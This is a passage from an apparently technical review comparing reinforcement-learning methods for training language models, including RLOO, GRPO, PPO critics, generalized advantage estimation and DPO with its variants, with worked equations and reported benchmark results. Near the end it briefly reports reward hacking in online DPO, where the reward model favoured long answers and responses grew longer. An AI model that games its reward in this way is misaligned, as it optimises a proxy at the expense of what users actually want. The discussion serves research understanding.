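RLOO beats PPO in every comparison, but much of the gap comes from changes other than removing the critic. The vanilla policy gradient drops PPO's clipping and sets λ to 1, but still trains a network to predict the baseline. With Llama, those two changes account for 20.3 of the 32.1 points between PPO and RLOO with four responses. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average and treating the response as one action adds 3.0 points, and RLOO's use of four responses adds the other 8.8. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these tasks don't need a critic than that a critic does harm.

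PPO may also have been a weak baseline. Its Llama responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. None of the methods in that comparison averaged more than about 105 tokens, so assigning credit to each token separately could not help much. Solutions to hard math problems, by contrast, can run to thousands of tokens.

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to longer answers of up to 1,024 tokens. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 math questions, sampling 64 responses to each and scoring them with a reward model. The policy was updated only once per batch, so PPO-style clipping had no effect. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. These figures compare the model before and after GRPO, so they show that training without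 a critic can work, but not how PPO would have done on the same questions.

### Does the policy's own backward pass assign credit?

According to classical reinforcement learning theory, giving every token the same advantage should work badly for long responses. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that it works because the policy's backward pass already carries some of the information a critic would provide.

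One argument for doing without a critic starts with an idealized policy in which every step, including the choice of a token, is a smooth function. The backward pass through such a policy computes how sensitive the final reward is to the policy's internal state at each earlier step. On average, that sensitivity equals the gradient of the expected future reward, which is the quantity a perfect critic would predict. The policy therefore gets information about how to improve each state without a separate network to estimate its value.

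A real language model picks discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through that choice. But they can also travel through attention, the mechanism by which each position in the text draws directly on the internal states of earlier positions. Asadulaev and colleagues show that what gets lost at each token is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution (its uncertainty) and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The loss is small when the policy is nearly certain of the next token, as it often is after pretraining. The square root makes it shrink slowly, though. At 1% of the maximum entropy, the bound is still 10% of its largest value. The errors also add up over the tokens that follow, so the guarantee may be weak for long responses, which is where credit assignment matters most.

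Another gap in the argument is that GRPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage. The gradients can reflect how earlier internal states made later tokens more or less likely, but they don't show at which step a solution went wrong.

The experiments don't settle the question either. Asadulaev and colleagues took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and trained each with GRPO to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. They predicted each checkpoint's improvement from the quality of its gradient signal and its remaining room to improve. The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. When combined with the reward before training, they had a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward. These results give some support for using the predictions to choose a checkpoint. But the reward was the probability of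 a single correct answer token, so the task didn't require assigning credit among many tokens.

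## When does a critic repay its cost?

GRPO and RLOO save the memory and compute of a critic, but they need several responses to each prompt to form a baseline. The extra responses can outweigh those savings when each one takes a lot of compute to generate, as it does for agents that work on a task over many turns. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks in a computer terminal and estimate in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, reports that attempting software tasks took 81.8% of the run time for an 8-billion-parameter model, even though this stage had four times as many GPUs as training. A critic may therefore save more compute than it uses if it lets the policy learn more from each response.

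### Generalized advantage estimation

A critic's token-by-token predictions allow more than one way to judge a step. Training can compare the final reward with the prediction before the step, or it can compare the predictions before and after the step. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two. It starts from the change in the prediction, plus any reward $r_t$ that arrives at that step:

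$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction from the text so far. The advantage adds the later changes too, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each step:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a policy attempts a math problem in four steps, makes a mistake in the third, and gets a reward of 0.

| Step | Prediction before the step | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
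|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.01 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.18 | −0.6 |
| 3 (the mistake) | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.55 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.3 |

At λ = 1 the changes add up to the final reward minus the prediction, so the two correct steps get a penalty, much as they would in GRPO. At λ = 0 they get credit. But this works only because the critic's prediction fell after the mistake. If it had predicted 0.8 before step 4, the mistake would have received +0.1 and the harmless last step −0.8.

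Such an error is a bias, so more responses won't correct it if the critic keeps making it. At λ = 1, the same misjudgement changes only the advantage of step 4, and it adds noise without bias because the prediction serves only as a baseline. But each advantage then includes noise from everything that happens later in the response. Lower values of λ reduce that noise by relying more on the critic's later predictions, a technique called bootstrapping.

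### Why critics failed on long chains of reasoning

When the only reward comes at the end, its weight in the advantage of a token $n$ steps earlier is $\lambda^n$. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, that weight is 0.6% after 100 tokens and practically zero after 1,000, so early in a long solution the policy learns almost entirely from the critic's predictions. If the critic's training targets use the same $\lambda$, its early predictions are also trained mostly on its later ones.

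*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures on long reasoning to two causes, this decay and the critic's initialization. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reasoning models that also handle images, describes initializing the critic from a reward model as typical. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, so its score for half a solution can be far from the reward that the full solution will earn. The early advantages are then wrong, and the policy can stop reasoning at length before the critic improves.

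The repaired method, VC-PPO, first freezes the policy and trains the critic on the rewards the policy's responses earn. It also trains the critic with λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength, while the policy can use a separate, lower λ to reduce noise. VC-PPO clearly beat ordinary PPO on math, programming and science benchmarks, and removing either repair made it worse.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept these ideas and also made the policy's λ depend on the length $H$ of the response:

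$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With α = 0.5, λ is 0.998 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. In both cases, the final reward keeps about 14% of its weight at the first token. A larger α means less bootstrapping. VAPO adds seven techniques to PPO, and Yue and colleagues report that it beat GRPO and DAPO on the AIME 2024 math competition with a 32-billion-parameter model. Because VAPO makes so many changes at once, that result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critic.

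Small differences in λ matter a great deal at these lengths. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) found that λ = 0.999888, which leaves the final reward 40% of its weight after 8,192 tokens, gave significantly better results than λ = 1 on a set of reasoning puzzles. They point out that earlier studies, including Ahmadian and colleagues', compared λ = 1 only with values so low that the final reward had little influence. The finding that less bootstrapping is always better may therefore reflect which values were tested.

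### PPO and GRPO in matched runs

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use one batch size and a narrow set of tasks. Wei and colleagues did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task difficulty. Both methods updated the policy by the same rule and trained on the same number of responses per update, so they differed mainly in how they calculated advantages.

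The math runs trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 problems, with three random seeds. The terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on tasks of up to 64 turns, with one seed. GRPO sampled up to 16 responses to each prompt, and PPO sampled one. PPO used VAPO's length-dependent λ and a pretrained critic. The table gives average test scores in percent.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
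|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Math | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Math | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Math | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Math | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

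On math, the best version of PPO leads GRPO by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes. On the terminal tasks, PPO's lead reaches 5.9 points. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO ties with the two versions of PPO that bootstrap lightly and beats the one that bootstraps heavily. A second training seed could shift the terminal scores, but PPO leads by at least 2.9 points in all four terminal comparisons at the smaller batch sizes.

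Some of PPO's lead may come from training on more tasks per update. With 128 responses per update, GRPO's groups of 16 cover only eight tasks, while PPO covers 128. Wei and colleagues measured how group size affects the gradient and found that groups of 16 were close to the best choice for GRPO in math. They didn't repeat this measurement for terminal agents.

These results also help explain earlier claims in favor of critics. According to Wei and colleagues, VAPO used batches of 512 responses, and SAO, a more recent critic-based method, used 128. PPO led at both batch sizes in the terminal tasks.

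### Why larger batches favour GRPO

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely each update points in the direction of the true gradient. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

The alignment $c$ is the cosine that unlimited responses would give, so bias lowers it. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the gradient varies between responses. A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but can't raise the cosine above $c$.

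Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 128 responses, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 8,192 responses, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 2,170 responses. GRPO can have perfect alignment, at least without the division by the standard deviation. PPO with light bootstrapping loses little alignment, so it stays competitive at large batch sizes.

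Longer tasks make the noise worse because a single reward guides more actions. Wei and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the upper limit on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions. They tested this on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. In both, they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. When episodes grew from five actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the runner.

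As expected, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO on the pendulum rose with the number of actions, from 4 with five actions to 256 with 25 and 65,536 with 200. For the runner with 200 actions, the two lightly bootstrapped versions still led at 65,536, the largest batch tested.

The formula predicted the measured cosines closely, but the critic lowered the noise scale less reliably. PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons on the running task. The gradient measurements covered only small networks on control tasks, so they make the explanation plausible for language models but don't confirm it.

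### GPU-hours with and without a critic

PPO can save a lot of generation because it scores better than GRPO at small batch sizes. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. A team that trains a single policy would need all 50 of those hours, for a total of about 141, or 41% of GRPO's total.

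At 2,048 responses per update, the scores were equal and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less compute. Savings of about this size are expected. If generation takes 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours, a critic that takes as much compute to train as the policy can add at most about 20% to the total, and removing it would save about 17%. GRPO also skips training on groups whose rewards are all the same, which may explain some of the remaining savings.

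In agent training, a critic needs fairly few extra resources and can protect against poor results, but it can't improve on what a large enough batch already achieves. For the math model, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update reached the highest average score and used less compute than any run with a larger batch.

The estimates assume an efficient system with no idle GPUs. They also leave out the CPUs that run the agents' commands, and counting those would favour methods that need fewer attempts. Wei and colleagues didn't vary the size of the policy or the critic, so the crossing points could be quite different for larger models.

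### One response per prompt

Groups cause another problem when generation and training run at the same time. A group is ready only when its slowest response is finished, and by then the policy may have changed several times. SAO, the method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), samples one response per prompt to keep the training data more recent. The paper also argues that groups don't suit settings where the environment allows only one attempt, such as learning from tasks as they arrive.

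*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that a carefully designed critic, with one response per prompt, matched or beat group methods on math and on tasks graded with written criteria, using models of 1.5 billion and 30 billion parameters. Its recipe keeps the critic's predictions within the possible range of rewards, trains the critic on the final reward and adapts λ to the response's length. The paper compared methods at equal numbers of responses but didn't count the critic's compute and memory. The results are good evidence that critics can learn reliably, but they don't establish that critics make training cheaper.

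### Smaller critics

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest critic that could guide a large policy. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic worked for an 8-billion-parameter policy, but a 14-billion-parameter policy needed a 4-billion-parameter critic.

AsyPPO uses two small critics and averages their predictions. Adding a second critic alone hardly helped, because both started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same data and made nearly the same errors. AsyPPO therefore trains both critics on every prompt but gives each one different responses, so their errors differ and partly cancel. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics trained this way could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy. Using more than two brought no comparable gain.

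AsyPPO used 20% less peak memory than PPO with a full-size critic, and each training step took about 20 seconds less. At 18 bytes per parameter, replacing a 14-billion-parameter critic with two 1.7-billion-parameter critics should cut the memory for the trained networks by 38%. The measured saving is smaller, probably because peak memory also includes activations and other temporary data.

With two 4-billion-parameter critics, AsyPPO scored about 3 points higher than GRPO on average. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having critics, because AsyPPO also ignores the advantages at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most and stops encouraging exploration at the 20% where they disagree most. In separate tests with heavy reuse of data, ignoring those advantages by itself added about 6 points. AsyPPO uses less memory than PPO, but it worked best with 32 responses per prompt,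 so it gives up PPO's option of sampling only one.

### Critics with extra information

A critic can use information that the policy doesn't have, such as a reference answer or other responses to the same prompt. As with any baseline, this doesn't bias training if the information doesn't depend on what the policy writes next, and neither of these examples does.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested critics given extra information, using a 4-billion-parameter policy. The critic saw the solution on reasoning puzzles and Sudoku, and three other responses with their rewards on a task about predicting a program's inputs and outputs. The informed critic gave better results than an ordinary one in every setting, and better results than the group average wherever they compared the two. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic almost has to solve the puzzle to tell whether a half-filled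 grid can still be completed. However, these results are rewards during training, and the critics used compute that the group average didn't need.

The evidence from math is less encouraging. In one of Wei and colleagues' runs, a critic that saw the reference solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards by the last token of a response, while an ordinary critic explained 53%. Yet the two kinds of critic produced policies with average test scores at most 0.3 points apart. Their predictions were almost equally good near the start of a response, when the policy still has most of its choices to make, which may be why the large improvement at the end made so little difference. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* also found that the benefit of seeing the solution depends on the task, and that critics that see it can overfit when there is little data.

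For teams that already use groups, Venkatraman and colleagues propose a mixture called TETHER. Its baseline combines the average reward of the other responses, $b$, with the critic's prediction, $V$:

$$(1-\rho)\,b + \rho V$$

Training starts with ρ = 0, which is the same as RLOO. After each batch, ρ is moved towards the value that would have predicted the rewards best, and the result is used for the next batch. If the other responses have an average reward of 0.67, the critic predicts 0.40, and ρ is 0.25, then the baseline is 0.60.

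TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on two, tied on one and lost on Sudoku. It limits the damage from a poor critic early in training, but it needs compute for both the group and the critic.

### Critics that reason before they predict

An ordinary critic makes its prediction in a single forward pass. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this may not be enough computation to judge a partial solution, however large the network is. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy, with ten training runs at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between runs.

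GenAC uses a critic that writes out its reasoning. For each segment of about 120 tokens in a response, the critic writes about 300 tokens, ending with a score from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the same partial solution is more likely to succeed when a stronger model finishes it. Critics of this kind became more accurate with size. They also needed training on the policy's actual results. GPT-5, with the same prompt but no such training, had 2.5 times the squared error of the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

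The policy improved only modestly with GenAC. GenAC averaged 51.9% on six math benchmarks in a single run, compared with 50.9% for VC-PPO and 50.0% for GRPO, each over three runs. Its advantage over VC-PPO came entirely from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged slightly lower than VC-PPO.

Shan and colleagues' main figure for GenAC is 2.1 times the compute of PPO per training step. They also give a range of 1.9 to 3.8 times, depending on how many segments the critic judges, but their formulas show that this range is relative to GRPO. Compared with GRPO, PPO uses 1.8 times as much compute, and the version of GenAC in the main experiment uses 3.8 times as much.

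Wall-clock time could grow even more, because the critic generates about 2.5 tokens for each of the policy's, and generation is slow for the arithmetic it involves. All methods trained for 200 steps, so GRPO used less than a quarter of GenAC's total compute once pretraining is included. Shan and colleagues report that the other methods had begun to level off, so more steps alone might not have closed the gap. But they didn't test whether GRPO could have closed it by using as much compute as GenAC, with larger batches.

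## Can preferences train the policy without a reward model?

A method that drops the critic still needs a reward model, or a program that checks answers, to score the policy's responses. DPO needs neither because it trains the policy on preference pairs, with a loss almost identical to the one that trains a reward model. DPO is appealing partly because reward models are hard to train well, and Xiao and Zhu warn that a poor one can badly distort what the policy learns.

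### From the PPO objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that PPO maximizes and solved it on paper. For one prompt $x$, the objective is the average net reward of the policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

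$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \,\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for responses with high rewards. These scaled values don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

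The objective now equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Suppose there are two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The scaled values are 2.17 and 1.48, $Z$ is 3.65, and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The better response becomes more likely, but the KL penalty keeps the policy from giving it all the probability.

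For a real model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{188}$ responses of 40 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the logarithms of the probability ratios are −0.30 and +0.70. Adding $\log Z$, which is 1.30, recovers the rewards of 1 and 2.

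The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

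### One update

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later, with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred response, and 37% as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is about 0.55.

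The update follows the gradient of the loss:

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-0.3)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

The gradient step makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a weight of 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043. If the step moves the log-ratios to +2.1 and −1.1, the loss falls from 0.554 to 0.546. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the policy already ranks correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model can degenerate.

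The calculation uses only four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. DPO therefore trains one network and keeps one frozen. It has no critic, and it generates no responses during training because the dataset already contains them.

### The reward model inside the policy

The DPO loss trains $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the same way that the usual loss trains a reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. After training with DPO, a team can score any new response by comparing its log-probability under the policy with its log-probability under the reference model. DPO therefore trains a reward model that shares its weights with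 the policy.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested how well implicit and explicit reward models rank responses they haven't seen. They trained both kinds on the same preferences, using networks of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the same source, the two were about equal, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, but the differences were modest. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

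Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced much of the gap between explicit and implicit reward models to the implicit models' sensitivity to wording. They trained both kinds to prefer four handwritten responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

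An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response, and paraphrases have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability leaves less for the others. Making "yes" more probable as the first word can therefore make "certainly" less probable, although both express agreement.

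With real chat data and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit rewards were again less accurate than the explicit ones on paraphrased and translated responses. On math and code, which were unlike the training data, they did about as well or better. DPO therefore generalizes worse to some kinds of new data, but not all. This weakness affects the policy as well as the scoring, because if the implicit reward ranks a bad response above a good one, training has raised the bad response's probability relative to the good one's.

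An experiment by Razin and colleagues counts against another explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses, which can be harder than recognizing them. The task was to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model couldn't write a single correct route, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

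DPO's implicit reward depends on the change in a response's probability. If a correct answer goes from one chance in $10^{20}$ to one in $10^{18}$, its implicit reward rises by 0.46 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, but the policy will still practically never write it. A low DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that the policy's own responses have improved.

### Training on responses the policy didn't write

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example of what can go wrong with a fixed dataset. There are three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair says that the first beats the second. If the policy gives these two probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

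$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time fits the data perfectly, although nobody judged the third response. The exact solution of PPO's objective can't do this, because it multiplies the reference probability by a finite number, so a response with zero reference probability still has zero probability.

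No real language model gives a response zero probability, and an explicit reward model can also overrate responses outside its training data. But PPO applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy generates, while DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

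They also tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and safety, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already trained on other data to follow instructions. DPO raised the share of safe responses from 41.6% to 55.4%, while PPO raised it to 99.5%. DPO reached 71.8% when the starting model was first fine-tuned on safe responses from SafeRLHF. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended a similar step for datasets whose responses came from another model.

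Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the figure to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but made the model less helpful. This fits the view in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that DPO is highly sensitive to noisy data. According to the survey, a separate reward model can smooth out some label noise.

### When the preferred response becomes less probable

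The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, but in the first case the preferred response is only 37% as probable as it was under the reference model. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both responses in the pair.

Some of this decline can be correct. In the example with two responses, the best policy lowers the probability of the response with a reward of 1 from 0.80 to 0.60 because the other response is better. If a labeler had compared that response with a worse one, they would have preferred it, but its probability should still fall.

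Training doesn't always lower the probabilities of preferred responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on fresh responses to math problems, and the probabilities of the preferred ones didn't fall substantially. Adding a term to the loss to raise them directly brought no benefit.

### IPO and KTO

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a policy that trains long enough on a pair can keep widening it. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that penalizes distance from a target gap between the two log-ratios. With IPO's regularization setting at 0.1, the target is 5, so training would widen the worked example's gap of 3 but reduce a gap of 8.

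*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from individual responses labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. This suits a product that collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses. KTO needs as many models as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), since both compare the policy with a reference model. The variants ORPO and SimPO don't use a reference model.

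Changes to the loss tend to bring small gains. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) tests its own variant, CPO, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. CPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, was 25.15%, compared with 24.60% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts, CPO scored 3.7 points higher than DPO.

### DPO and PPO on the same preferences

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. PPO did better than DPO in two larger comparisons in 2024.

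Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's responses won 42% of comparisons and DPO's won 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was much larger on programming contests. PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model's pass rate on the CodeContests test set from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero and left the model producing many meaningless snippets of code.

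A score of zero suggests a failed run, so it isn't a good estimate of how much performance DPO usually loses. PPO needed careful tuning too. On the easiest problems in another programming benchmark, APPS, the first version of PPO cut the pass rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model then raised it to 44.4%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods, using the same labeled data from each of five preference datasets, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It was better at coding (+2.9), safety (+2.3) and reasoning (+1.3) but worse at truthfulness (−2.5). The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. DPO's average score ranged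 from 54.7 with the worst dataset to 61.0 with the best.

Unlike DPO, PPO can also use a reward model larger than the policy and train on prompts that have no preference data. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on grade-school math from 53% to 58%, although the overall average rose by only 0.6 points. With the larger reward model and prompts from the math benchmark's own training set, math accuracy reached 62%. The smaller reward model did worse on prompts unlike those it had trained on, so a separate reward model doesn't guarantee good generalization.

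### Online and iterative DPO

The DPO loss works with responses from any source, including the current policy. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses after each round of training, these are labeled, and the next round trains on the new pairs. Online DPO does this at every update. Human labelers would be too slow, so the labels usually come from a reward model or, for questions with a known answer, from a program.

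The implicit reward can also label responses, which avoids an extra network. Lin and colleagues compared the two options on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Ordinary DPO raised its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward and to 13.9% with labels from a separate reward model. In this test, most of the benefit of fresh responses required a separate reward model.

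Lanchantin and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and varied how often the policy generated new responses. For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. For math, a program checked the answers, and DPO trained the policy on one correct and one incorrect response. The offline runs used only responses generated by the starting model. The table gives percent accuracy for math, and a win rate and a score for chat.

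| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, new responses every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

For this model, training on fresh responses mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. On Math500, switching from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points, while online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6. In chat, online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard. Neither averaging the DPO loss over every pair of correct and incorrect responses nor adding GRPO's loss to it made much difference.

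The choice of training data may explain part of the difference between the math results and the failures in Xu and colleagues' programming tests. When all of a model's attempts at an APPS problem failed, their iterative DPO used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so it was still training partly on text that the policy hadn't written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems. However, the tasks and models also differed.

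Reward hacking becomes a problem again once the reward model is back. The chat reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and responses grew longer during training. Online DPO on chat alone also cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and math together raised it to 57.3%. DPO runs often diverged suddenly until Lanchantin and colleagues changed an optimizer setting.

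No method clearly wins in newer comparisons with small models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores of 4.94 for PPO, 4.70 for DPO and 4.69 for GRPO with SmolLM-3B. With Llama-3.2-3B, PPO comes last at 6.23, behind DPO at 6.45 and GRPO at 6.36. None of the three methods improved on its starting model by more than 0.12, so these runs are weak evidence about which method is better. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a small model for statistics, chose DPO after three GRPO configurations gave unstable results. This supports the claim that DPO is easier to get working more than the claim that it produces better models.

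Online DPO needs the same three networks as GRPO if a reward model labels its pairs, but its update takes less computation. If both methods sample eight responses to a prompt, GRPO trains on all eight, which takes the equivalent of 24 forward passes, while DPO trains on two, which takes the equivalent of six. Both still have to generate all eight responses, which is usually the slowest part.

Iterative DPO can also save memory, because the reward model doesn't have to stay on the GPUs after it has labeled the responses for the next round.

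## Is the frozen reference copy needed?

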